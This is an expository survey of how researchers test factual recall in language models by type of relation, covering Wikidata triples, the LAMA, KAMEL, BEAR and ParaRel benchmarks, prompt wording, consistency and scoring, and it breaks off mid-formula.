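# Testing factual recall in language models by type of relation

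## Facts, relations and what a recall test measures

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it picks up facts in the process. Given "The capital of France is", a good model continues with "Paris", even without a document that contains the answer. Researchers call this factual recall, and it works far better for some kinds of fact than for others. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested 47 kinds on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each prompt began with eight solved examples. With eight of the 24 countries on the list used as examples, GPT-J named the capitals of all 16 others. For a list of 994 people, it named about 183 mothers, fewer than one in five.

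A similar split appears without solved examples. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models on bare prompts such as "The capital of X is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals right, but Pythia, a family of open research models, scored 0% on book authors in every version up to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap is smaller in larger models. LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, named about 614 of the 994 mothers in the test by Hernandez and colleagues.

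### Writing facts as triples

English has dozens of ways to ask for the same fact, so researchers first write the fact as a triple, which does not depend on wording. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). The question gives the subject and the relation, and the answer is the object. The direction of the relation therefore determines what the test asks for. A test built on (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy), an example from Hernandez and colleagues, would ask for a country rather than a city.

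Many tests take their triples from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Wikidata gives every thing it describes a number that starts with Q (Johnny Cash is Q42775) and every relation, or "property", a number that starts with P. Capital is P36, mother P25, father P22 and date of birth P569. A researcher who reports a result for P36 identifies the relation exactly, whatever the language or wording of the questions. But a question may have more than one correct answer, because a property can hold several values. Marie Curie's occupation, for example, is both physicist and chemist. P36 has a rule that a territory should have a single capital, but the rule only flags possible errors and allows exceptions. Some values also hold only for a certain date, such as a population figure for 2011. Wikidata can record the date, but the triple alone leaves it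 out.

A prompt template turns the triple into a question using a sentence with a slot for the subject. For P25, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses "The name of the mother of X is", where X is the slot. A short program can fill the slot with a thousand names. The model continues each sentence, and the researcher compares the continuation with the object in the database. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built the first such test, LAMA, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence that states the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". This definition is convenient, but it makes knowledge of a fact depend on a single sentence.

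### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Transformers process text as tokens, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, can be whole words or smaller pieces. Each word in "The capital of France is" is common enough to be a single token in most models, while the name of a little-known person's mother may take four or five. Models are trained by next-token prediction. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not distinguish facts from clichés, so a recall test uses the same kind of prediction, but on sentences whose next word completes a statement of fact.

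For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. It starts out as a fixed vector for that token, and a stack of layers then revises it (28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B, 32 in Llama-3-8B). Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, also known as an MLP or multi-layer perceptron. Both work by addition. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

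$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The hidden state is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything that each part has added so far. This lets researchers separate it into its terms and look for the part that contributed "Paris".

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many parallel attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every hidden state. The larger the dot product of one token's query $q$ and another token's key $k$, the more of the second token's value the head adds to the first token's hidden state. The weights are $\mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In models that predict the next token, a token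 receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The word order of a template therefore affects which information each token can receive. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" can influence the hidden state of "France", but in "France's capital is" it can't, because it comes after "France".

The feed-forward network handles one token at a time. It consists of neurons, often many thousands per layer, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives its output as a sum over them:

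$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are two vectors belonging to neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that, roughly, lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. A neuron whose $k_i$ matches the incoming state adds its $v_i$ to the total, and the rest add little. The network can therefore be read as a kind of lookup table, where facts about France could sit in neurons that respond to France. The lookup is seldom that clean because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a single neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

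When a model processes "The capital of France is", much of what matters for the answer happens at "France" in the earlier layers. Feed-forward networks add attributes of the country to the hidden state there, and by about the middle of the model that state holds enough to answer many different questions about France. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with the jazz musician Miles Davis. The hidden state at his name comes to hold both his instrument, the trumpet, and his birthplace, Alton, Illinois.

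The model predicts the answer from the hidden state of the last token, "is", so information about the relation and the country must reach that token. The relation seems to arrive first. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports an experiment on four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experimenters took the last token's hidden state from one prompt, pasted it into the model's run on another prompt and checked which answer the model gave. The pasted state carried over the relation (that the answer should be a capital) 10 to 16 tested layers before it carried over the country.

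Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that models get from a country to its capital by something close to plain addition. Feed-forward networks add a vector that plays a key part in getting from Poland to Warsaw, or from China to Beijing. Hernandez and colleagues cite other research that gives a larger role to attention heads that specialise in reading out particular relations. Both could be right, since tracing one path to an answer does not rule out others. After the last layer, a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ turn the hidden state $h$ of "is" into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores $Wh + b$ into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the model has passed this question.

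### Encoding, recall and guessing

A single pass or fail is hard to interpret. If GPT-J gets someone's mother wrong, its weights may not contain the name, or they may contain it but that prompt doesn't elicit it. If GPT-J gets the mother right, it may have guessed. Researchers say a fact is encoded if it is stored in the weights, and recalled if a question elicits it. An accuracy figure doesn't separate encoding, recall and guessing.

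Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated encoding from recall in an experiment with invented countries and capitals. They trained one copy of a small model, Pythia-410M, on 1,000 facts written only as plain statements. They trained a second copy on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions, commands and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies on identical plain statements of 1,000 new facts. When prompted with "The capital of X is", both copies gave the new capitals more than 99% of the time. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that appeared in neither copy's training, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%.

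The first copy had still learned the capitals, although a test using only the list-style prompt would have suggested that it had learned none. When the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one that the plain statement produces, it answered 96.3% of the list-style prompts correctly. Using a random vector of the same size instead did not restore any correct answers.

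These were small models and made-up facts. For large commercial models, whose weights are closed, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define both notions by behaviour. They draw eight answers to each question $q$ and compute a grade

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ counts the correct answers and $i_q$ the incorrect ones. A model *encodes* a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would come. It *knows* the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on every one of four questions without the passage: two wordings that ask for the object, and two that go in reverse and ask for the subject. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Scale mainly helped with encoding. Within Google's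 Gemma 3 family, the step from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors that remained.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. Reverse questions are also harder for nearly every model. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. A test with only direct questions, where the object is the answer, would show a smaller gap, but GPT-5 would still miss 17.1% of its encoded facts.

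How much guessing distorts a result depends mainly on the relation's answer range, the number of distinct objects it can take. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 88 for the constellation of a star (P59) and 371,609 for a person's mother (P25). A random guess would be right about once in 88 tries for constellations and almost never for mothers. Models can guess better than that by giving the most common answer or using clues in the subject, such as a person's name that suggests a native language. A correct answer about a mother is therefore decent evidence that the model has encoded the fact, and stronger evidence than a correct answer about a native language. Guessing the most common answer does little to explain GPT-J's perfect score on capitals, because hardly any two countries share a capital.

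### Why researchers compare relations

A few hundred questions about the same relation can help separate these possibilities, which a single question cannot do. The questions share a template, so a researcher can reword all of them at once and count how many answers change. They also share a range of answers, so the researcher can work out what score guessing alone would produce. The model may also use the same mechanism to answer them. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace the model's computation, from the subject's hidden state to the answer, with one matrix and one offset per relation. For almost half of the relations, this simple replacement gave the same answer as GPT-J more than 60% of the time. For the chief executives of companies, no version of it matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named dozens of them correctly.

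However, using the same template for different relations does not make them comparable. In a five-relation version of the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the model trained only on plain statements had learned capitals and birth years equally well, but it correctly answered 0.2% of the list-style prompts for capitals and 34.4% of those for birth years, apparently because a year follows a colon more readily than a city name does.

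Each relation is also tested on different subjects. The 24 countries in the GPT-J test are written about constantly, while not all of the 994 people are as famous. Fame affects recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from much-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from little-visited ones, but directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second. Some of the gap between capitals and mothers may therefore come from the subjects rather than the relations. One way to test this would be to ask for the birthplaces of the same 994 people.

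## Choosing relations and sorting them into types

Capitals and mothers are two of many relations. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, matched Wikidata against the English Wikipedia and found facts for 1,493 relations. A test can cover only some of these, and its results depend on which ones researchers pick and how they group them.

### LAMA and its three groups

Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, the 2019 test, from four sources. They took places of birth, dates of birth and places of death from Google-RE, a set of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, supplied 16 relations with statements such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, supplied 305 questions. The largest part came from T-REx, which pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text that states them. The team took 41 relations from it, with at most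 1,000 facts each and 34,039 in all. Most later research uses only this part of LAMA.

Petroni and colleagues sorted the 41 relations by cardinality. In a one-to-one relation, every subject has its own object, as countries have their own capitals. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object, as millions of people share a native language. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several objects, as Germany has several neighbours. The best model in the test was BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from 2018 that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It got 74.5% of the one-to-one facts right, 34.2% of the many-to-one facts and 24.3% of the many-to-many facts.

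These averages look like a clear effect of cardinality, but they conceal large differences. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give results for each relation, using the smaller BERT-base and LAMA's original prompts:

| Cardinality | Relations | BERT-large, average | BERT-base, lowest relation | BERT-base, highest relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 74.5% | capital, 62.1% | capital of, 73.8% |
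| Many-to-one | 23 | 34.2% | position played, 0.5% | manufacturer, 85.5% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 24.3% | country of citizenship, 0.0% | applies to jurisdiction, 70.5% |

The one-to-one group covers only the link between a place and its capital, asked in both directions, so its high average measures only recall of capitals. Within each of the other two groups, scores for individual relations differ far more than the group averages do. Some of the lowest scores also mostly reflect the prompts rather than the relation. BERT-base's score on citizenship rose from 0.0% to 41.5% with a different set of prompts.

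The labels are open to dispute. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), who built the later test *BEAR* to avoid LAMA's faults, list the same 41 relations as 7 many-to-one, 34 many-to-many and none one-to-one. They apparently count a relation as many-to-many if any subject has more than one listed answer, although only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 questions do. Cardinality can therefore describe either what a relation normally allows or what a particular set of facts contains, and researchers have to state which they mean.

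LAMA's other main limit is that every answer must be a single token in the vocabularies of all the tested models, which restricts the relations it can include. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of Google-RE's five relations because most of their answers were longer than one token, and a relation such as "mother of", whose answers are full names, would have few eligible answers. Models also split many country names into several tokens. Of the 194 that Wiland and colleagues checked, case-sensitive BERT splits 32%, and RoBERTa, a similar model, splits 88%.

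LAMA's facts are mostly correct. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and could confirm 97, although Kalo and Fichtel criticise the software that T-REx used to recognise names in text. A more common problem is that 35% of the sample had other correct answers besides the one listed. Petroni and colleagues had tried to allow for this by removing a subject's other known answers before ranking the model's predictions, but that works only if the data list those answers.

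### Other ways to sort relations

**Answer range.** Answers are easier to guess when a relation has few possible ones. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which tests recall in English and Persian, attributes part of the high accuracy on continents to there being only six possible answers, and gives a similar warning about religions, which have eight. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses answer range to choose relations. It starts from the 24 relations in EntityQuestions, which are written as questions, and keeps those that are hard to guess and well defined, meaning it is clear what type of answer is expected and how detailed it should be. "Where was she born?", for example, could call for a city or a country. Only four relations pass: manufacturer, record label, author and spouse.

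The number of possible answers for a relation depends on whether the researcher counts them in the source database or in the test itself. For example, Wikidata has 88 constellations, but the stars in the 47-relation test by Hernandez and colleagues belong to only 31 of them.

**Type of subject and object.** Relations can link people, places, companies, works, numbers or dates. Numbers and dates seem to be harder to recall. BERT-large got 16.1% of Google-RE's birthplaces right and 1.4% of its birth dates. In KAMEL, a much larger test than LAMA, models often scored about half as well on numbers as on names. When asked for birth years, they always gave plausible four-digit years, but OPT-13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, was off by 59 years on average.

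The range of possible answers explains part of this. OPT-13b scored 50.9% on the number of platform tracks at a railway station and 37.0% on a person's number of children, and both answers are usually small numbers. When Jang and colleagues trained a small model equally on invented capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years, it reproduced at least 98% of each in the wording it had learned. A year or a population figure is therefore not inherently harder to store than a city, at least in a small model given equal training on each.

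**Number of correct answers.** LAMA expects exactly one answer to every question. The LM-KBC Challenge (2025), a yearly contest in building database entries from language models, drops this assumption. Its fifth edition, at the AKBC conference on automated knowledge base construction, has six relations that differ in how many correct answers a question can have. For land borders, the correct answer for the Dominican Republic is Haiti alone, and for Mauritius it is an empty list. The Turing Award, a prize in computer science, has dozens of winners. A model can fail on such questions by stopping too early or by inventing an answer where there is none, and a test that always expects exactly one answer cannot detect either error.

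In KAMEL, all five models did best on questions with one correct answer. Their scores fell to a little over 5% on questions with two correct answers, and to between 1% and 5% on questions with more. Kalo and Fichtel point out that this comparison is flawed because they drew the solved examples in each prompt at random. Most of these examples had a single answer, so the prompt often didn't indicate that the model should list several.

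Some relations, such as a company's chief executive, have answers that change over time, while others, such as a person's mother, don't. A model trained before a company changes its chief executive will give the former chief executive's name, and the test will count it as wrong. Wiland and colleagues left out relations such as "residence" because these relations would favour models whose training data date from the same period as the test.

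**Direction.** A relation and its reverse can get different scores. BERT-base scored 73.8% on "capital of" and 62.1% on "capital", and OPT-13b in KAMEL scored 15.4% and 13.0%. But the two directions use different lists of subjects (233 and 702 in LAMA), which may explain the gap. Reversing a question can also change its cardinality, since a person has one mother but a mother may have several children.

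**Factual, commonsense and linguistic relations.** Factual relations are about particular things (the capital of Italy), commonsense relations are about general kinds of thing (the colour of bananas), and linguistic relations are about words (the past tense of "walk"). A model may be able to form "walked" from "walk" by a rule, without having stored that pair, but no rule would let it work out that the capital of Italy is Rome.

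Commonsense questions are hard to score because they tend to have many good answers. BERT-large got only 19.2% of the ConceptNet facts right, but the answers counted as wrong include "wings" for "Birds have ___", where the listed answer is "feathers".

**Overlap with other relations.** *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* adds another property, the number of Wikidata relations that link the same subject and object. For example, a bandleader may be both the founder and a member of a band. The more relations linked the same pairs, the less precisely a simple classifier identified the relation from a model's internal activity. This finding and the one for answer range are only correlations across 16 relations.

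### KAMEL and the 47-relation set

Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL to overcome several of LAMA's limits. It covers 234 relations, with 200 test questions for each and another 1,200 for training and tuning. Answers can be any length, with an average of 4.86 tokens, and can be years or other whole numbers. The test accepts alternative names, so "USA" counts for "United States of America". Of its 46,800 questions, 4,296 have more than one correct answer. To prevent easy guesses, the researchers removed most facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the sport of the Kenya national rugby league team.

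Because a question can have several answers, KAMEL reports F1, a score that combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers found. OPT-13b, the best of the five models, reached 17.6% when given ten solved examples. On the 40 relations KAMEL shares with LAMA, it scored 24.0% with KAMEL's facts and 52.9% with LAMA's. The model, relations and scoring method were the same, so the difference of almost 29 points must come from the facts' subjects, the length of their answers and how easy those answers are to guess.

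KAMEL has faults too. Its subjects are a random sample, so many are obscure, and some relations have one dominant answer. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds, mostly because nearly all the animals are Thoroughbred racehorses. KAMEL also has only one prompt per relation and requires an exact match with an accepted name, so a model can score zero because its answers are in the wrong form. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from Meta, scored 0% on singers' voice types when it answered freely and 45.3% when the researchers restricted its possible answers.

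Much of the research on mechanisms uses a different collection, the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues put together:

| Category | Relations | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | Miles Davis plays the trumpet |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | A banana is yellow |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | The past tense of "close" is "closed" |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | A doctor is a man |

Six of the factual relations came directly from Wikidata and the other 20 from CounterFact, a set of facts made for model-editing experiments. The researchers wrote the relations in the other categories themselves. The "correct" answers in the bias category are stereotypes, so a high score there shows that a model has learned an association rather than a fact.

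The collection is very uneven. Factual relations supply 87% of the facts, and the number per relation runs from 19 (the birth years of presidents) to 994 (mothers). Twenty-one of the 47 relations have fewer than 50 facts. The collection lists one answer per subject, even where several could be right, as with the colour of a fruit. The researchers checked only the first token of the model's answer. GPT-J splits the 962 mothers' names into tokens so that they begin with only 380 different ones, and a model can therefore pass by producing the right first name with the wrong surname. This hardly matters for most other relations, because the first token always identifies the answer in 26 of the 47. Hernandez and colleagues note that the collection has no numerical or physical relations and none that require several steps of reasoning.

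### Eight relations compared

The following table sorts eight relations along these lines. The counts come from the 47-relation set, which doesn't include shared borders.

| Relation | Normal cardinality | Facts / distinct answers | Subject → object | Correct answers | Over time | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | One-to-one | 24 / 24 | Place → place | Usually one | Rarely changes | One country |
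| Continent of a landmark | Many-to-one | 947 / 5 | Place → place | Usually one | Fixed | Very many landmarks |
| Native language | Many-to-one | 919 / 30 | Person → language | One, sometimes two | Fixed | Very many people |
| Mother | Many-to-one | 994 / 962 | Person → person | One | Fixed | One or more children |
| Chief executive | Nearly one-to-one | 298 / 287 | Company → person | Usually one | Changes often | Usually one company |
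| Constellation of a star | Many-to-one | 362 / 31 | Star → constellation | One | Fixed | Very many stars |
| University attended | Many-to-many | 91 / 69 | Person → organisation | None to several | Can grow | Very many people |
| Shared border | Many-to-many | – | Place → place | None to many | Rarely changes | The same question |

All eight are factual, so the broadest division doesn't separate them. Sorting by cardinality groups continents, native languages, constellations and mothers together. But OPT-13b's KAMEL scores on these four were 91.6%, 62.8%, 32.0% and 1.0%, so their average of 47% describes none of them. The scores fall as the number of distinct answers in the table rises, from 5 to 30, 31 and 962. Guessing probably explains part of this pattern.

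Sorting by type of answer groups "mother" with "chief executive" instead, because both answers are people. The two relations are also alike in the number of subjects per answer. "Mother" is many-to-one because siblings share a mother, but the 994 people include so few siblings that the relation is almost one-to-one in this set of facts. Sorting by change over time separates the two relations again.

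The number of distinct answers can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often each answer is correct. Capitals have 24 distinct answers and constellations have 31, but each capital is correct only once, while each constellation is correct for about 12 stars on average. A model that repeats one answer therefore gains much less on capitals than on constellations.

No single grouping fits all eight relations, so it is more informative to record every property of each relation and compare relations that differ in as few properties as possible. Native languages and constellations make a fairly good pair. Both are many-to-one, fixed in time and limited to about 30 answers, so none of these properties can explain why OPT-13b scored almost 31 points higher on native languages. Possible explanations that remain include the type of subject, how much has been written about it, and whether its name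 reveals the answer.

### Choosing the facts

Some relations are unsuitable however a researcher sorts them. Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and kept 78 for the larger version of their test. Besides relations that change, they dropped those for which Wikidata lists only some of the correct answers, such as the materials an object consists of. They also dropped relations whose subjects were too varied. "Country", for instance, applies to events, ships and websites as well as places, and no single sentence suits all of them.

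The next decision is how many facts to test per relation. If the facts are a random sample of $n$ and the true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points for 16 facts, 3.5 points for 200 and 1.6 points for 1,000. The 16 countries left in GPT-J's test on capitals are therefore enough to distinguish its accuracy on capitals from its accuracy on mothers, but not from an accuracy of 85% on another relation.

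However, a longer list usually includes less famous subjects. There are only about 200 countries, so LAMA reaches 702 capitals by including regions such as Sarajevo Canton, whose capital is Sarajevo. GPT-J named all 16 capitals in its test, BERT-base got 62.1% of LAMA's right, and OPT-13b scored 13.0% on KAMEL's 200. KAMEL's obscure places, longer answers and stricter matching are more plausible reasons for OPT-13b's low score than a lack of capacity, since the model is about twice the size of GPT-J. A score for "capital" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states which places the test covered.

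Wiland and colleagues chose well-known subjects, preferring those with Wikipedia pages in several languages. For the smaller version of their test, they excluded any subject whose page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. This makes it more likely that a model's training data included the fact, but the results apply only to well-known subjects. They also chose facts so that each answer to a relation is correct equally often, whereas in LAMA the answer to 72% of the questions about continents is Antarctica. Balancing the answers meant dropping some relations that lacked suitable facts, and the mix of answers no longer resembles the one in the database.

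Asking about the same subjects for every relation is the best protection against differences in fame. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a collection that lists 1,662 buildings under nine relations, including architect, location, height and year of completion. If a model recalls the locations but not the architects of the same buildings, the fame of the buildings can't be the reason. The architects may still appear less often in the training text, because an article that mentions a building is more likely to give its city than its designer. Relations can also share subjects only if they apply to the same kind of thing. The two relations in the GPT-J test can't, because one applies to countries and the other asks for a person's mother.

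## Wording the questions and scoring the answers

One bad template can make a model seem not to know a whole relation. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) tests BERT on the neighbours of countries. With the template "The neighbouring country of X is ___.", BERT's top answer was a correct neighbour for 80.0% of the countries. Without the full stop, it was correct for only 4.3%. BERT probably filled the final blank with punctuation or an ordinary word, because sentences in its training text rarely end without a full stop.

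Changing a template's vocabulary can also lower a model's score. Wiland and colleagues tested BERT-base on the relation "capital of", in which the model is given a city and must name the country. It scored 63% with "X is the capital of Y" and 65% with "X serves as the capital of Y", but 20% with "Y has its governmental seat in X". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the gap. Meta's Llama 2 models showed no such drop. The researchers suspect that BERT's training data, mainly Wikipedia, covered too narrow a range of writing styles. A template can therefore suit one model and not another, and a difference in scores between two relations may be due to their templates.

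### Consistency across paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured this problem across many relations. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with between 2 and 20 for each. They started from LAMA's own templates and added paraphrases from an earlier collection, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own writing. A fact with $n$ templates gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers, and consistency is the share of pairs that match:

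$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} [\hat{o}_k = \hat{o}_l].$$

Here $\hat{o}_k$ is the model's answer to template $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. For example, given three templates about the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, BERT-large answered Nissan, Renault and Renault. One of the three pairs matches, so the consistency is 33%, and the matching answer, Renault, is wrong. High consistency doesn't prove knowledge, since a program that always gives a relation's most common answer is perfectly consistent.

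On the 31 relations that should have one answer per subject, BERT-large had an average consistency of 61.1%. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original templates, 65.7% with at least one template and 29.5% with every template. An estimate of what BERT-large knew could therefore range from 30% to 66%, depending on how many wordings had to succeed. The upper figure is probably too high, because each extra template gives the model another chance to guess correctly, and the researchers let it choose only among answers that occur in the data for that relation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same two limits for newer models, and how often at least one paraphrase succeeds when the original wording fails.

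Relations differ in consistency as well as accuracy. BERT-large gave matching answers for 92% of the pairs on "capital of" but 44% on "owned by". Its accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated, so the relations that score lowest on one template are often also the ones where answers vary most with the choice of template.

Consistency has improved only slowly as models have grown. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models on a cleaned version of ParaRel. From 7 to 65 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, consistency from 67% to 71%, and the share of facts the model got right with every template from 36% to 43%. BERT-large had an accuracy of 48% and a consistency of 60% on the same version, so LLaMA-65B was 27 points more accurate but only 11 points more consistent.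 Clumsy templates, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", caused some of the remaining inconsistency in every model tested.

### Prompts that contain other information

Wording can also affect whether a model answers from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* repeats and extends a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, in which the prompt states a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. The researchers recorded whether the model favoured the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. They tested 31 models, varying the question but keeping the false statement fixed.

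Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, favoured the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases when the question had the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". This rose to 71.0% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, but the detailed results include this 95-point swing. Larger models were no less sensitive to phrasing. The swing was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, and in the Pythia family it grew from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 at 12 billion.

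These percentages measure how often a model chose one answer over another, not how many facts it can recall. Qwen3-14B clearly had the capitals stored, since two words were enough to make it give them despite the false statement. For a smaller model, a low figure may instead mean that it hadn't stored the answers, as with Pythia and book authors. Averaged over the 31 models, the memorised answer was chosen 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders. These averages also depend on both how much the models had stored and how easily a false statement overrode it.

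Irrelevant text in the prompt can also affect the answer. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 93% of cases, up from 29%. The same passage made several Qwen3 models and Mistral's Ministral-3 family repeat it less often. A recall test should therefore keep other text out of the prompt, or at least use the same text for every relation.

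In ordinary use, though, questions often come with context. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether models can still recall a fact when the question doesn't name its subject. In one example, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the question is which city Alex goes to. The model has to work out that "the country" is Germany before it can recall Berlin. They wrote such prompts for 1,742 facts from nine relations in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and compared how nine open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters answered these prompts and direct questions.

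Overall accuracy fell in all five languages, but the change varied by relation. Accuracy fell most for native languages, capitals and company headquarters, hardly changed for continents, and rose for manufacturers in English and Chinese. The researchers suggest that continents are stable because there are so few to choose from, but that can't be the whole explanation, since native languages also come from a fairly short list. The indirect prompts also use different words from the direct ones (one asks for the "de jure official language"), so part of the change may simply be an effect of wording. The names of the people in the stories made little difference. In English, Llama-8B scored between 79.3% and 80.0% whether the names were English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese.

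### Ways to elicit an answer

In the oldest method, the model fills in a blank. The researcher replaces the object with a mask, a special token that marks a gap, and takes the model's most probable token there as its answer. This suits BERT, which reads the text on both sides of the gap, but it is why LAMA limits answers to one token. A model that continues text from left to right can't use anything after the gap, so its template has to end where the answer begins.

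A direct question, such as "What is the capital of France?", avoids the limit on length. The model writes several tokens, and a program searches them for the right answer. The result then depends partly on how many tokens the model may write, because the right answer may come after the cutoff. In an example from *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B continued "Peter Grünberg was born in" with "Munich in 1939". The test was looking for the year, so a program that read only the first word would have missed it.

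Solved examples in the prompt can fix this. After two sentences of the form "Albert Einstein was born in 1879", the same model immediately answered 1939. It did so even when the examples used wrong years or invented people, which suggests that the examples mostly showed it what form the answer should take.

Wu and colleagues removed the question wording altogether. Their prompts are plain lists of subjects and objects, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to infer from the pairs that the relation is year of birth. This method needs more examples, and they have to be correct. With one pair before Grünberg's name, the model answered 2007, and with four it gave his birth year, 1939. When three of the four years were wrong, it answered 2007 again.

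Across many of LAMA's relations, four open models recalled an average of 61% of the facts when prompted with the lists, compared with 45% for templates written by people and 32% for templates that a program had collected from text. When the researchers made the models choose among 100 possible answers, these figures rose to 78%, 71% and 50%. The lists' lead over human templates shrank from 16 points to 7, so much of it came from showing the models the expected form of the answer rather than from making the question clearer.

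Lists without wording also avoid the hints a template can give about the answer. For the relation "position held", an earlier study found that "X is elected Y" worked better than "X has the position of Y". But "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, so the better score may not reflect better recall. Training a prompt to maximise accuracy carries an even greater risk that the prompt itself supplies information about the answers.

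### BEAR and the ranking of statements

Another approach is to write out every possible answer as a complete statement and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to test models this way. Its standard version has 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with three templates per relation. In 46 of the relations, many subjects share an answer. Each of these relations has about 150 facts and between 5 and 25 possible answers, which are correct equally often. The other 14 are one-to-one, each with up to 60 facts and a different answer for each fact.

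To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, the program writes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on through the list. It then picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{m_a} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

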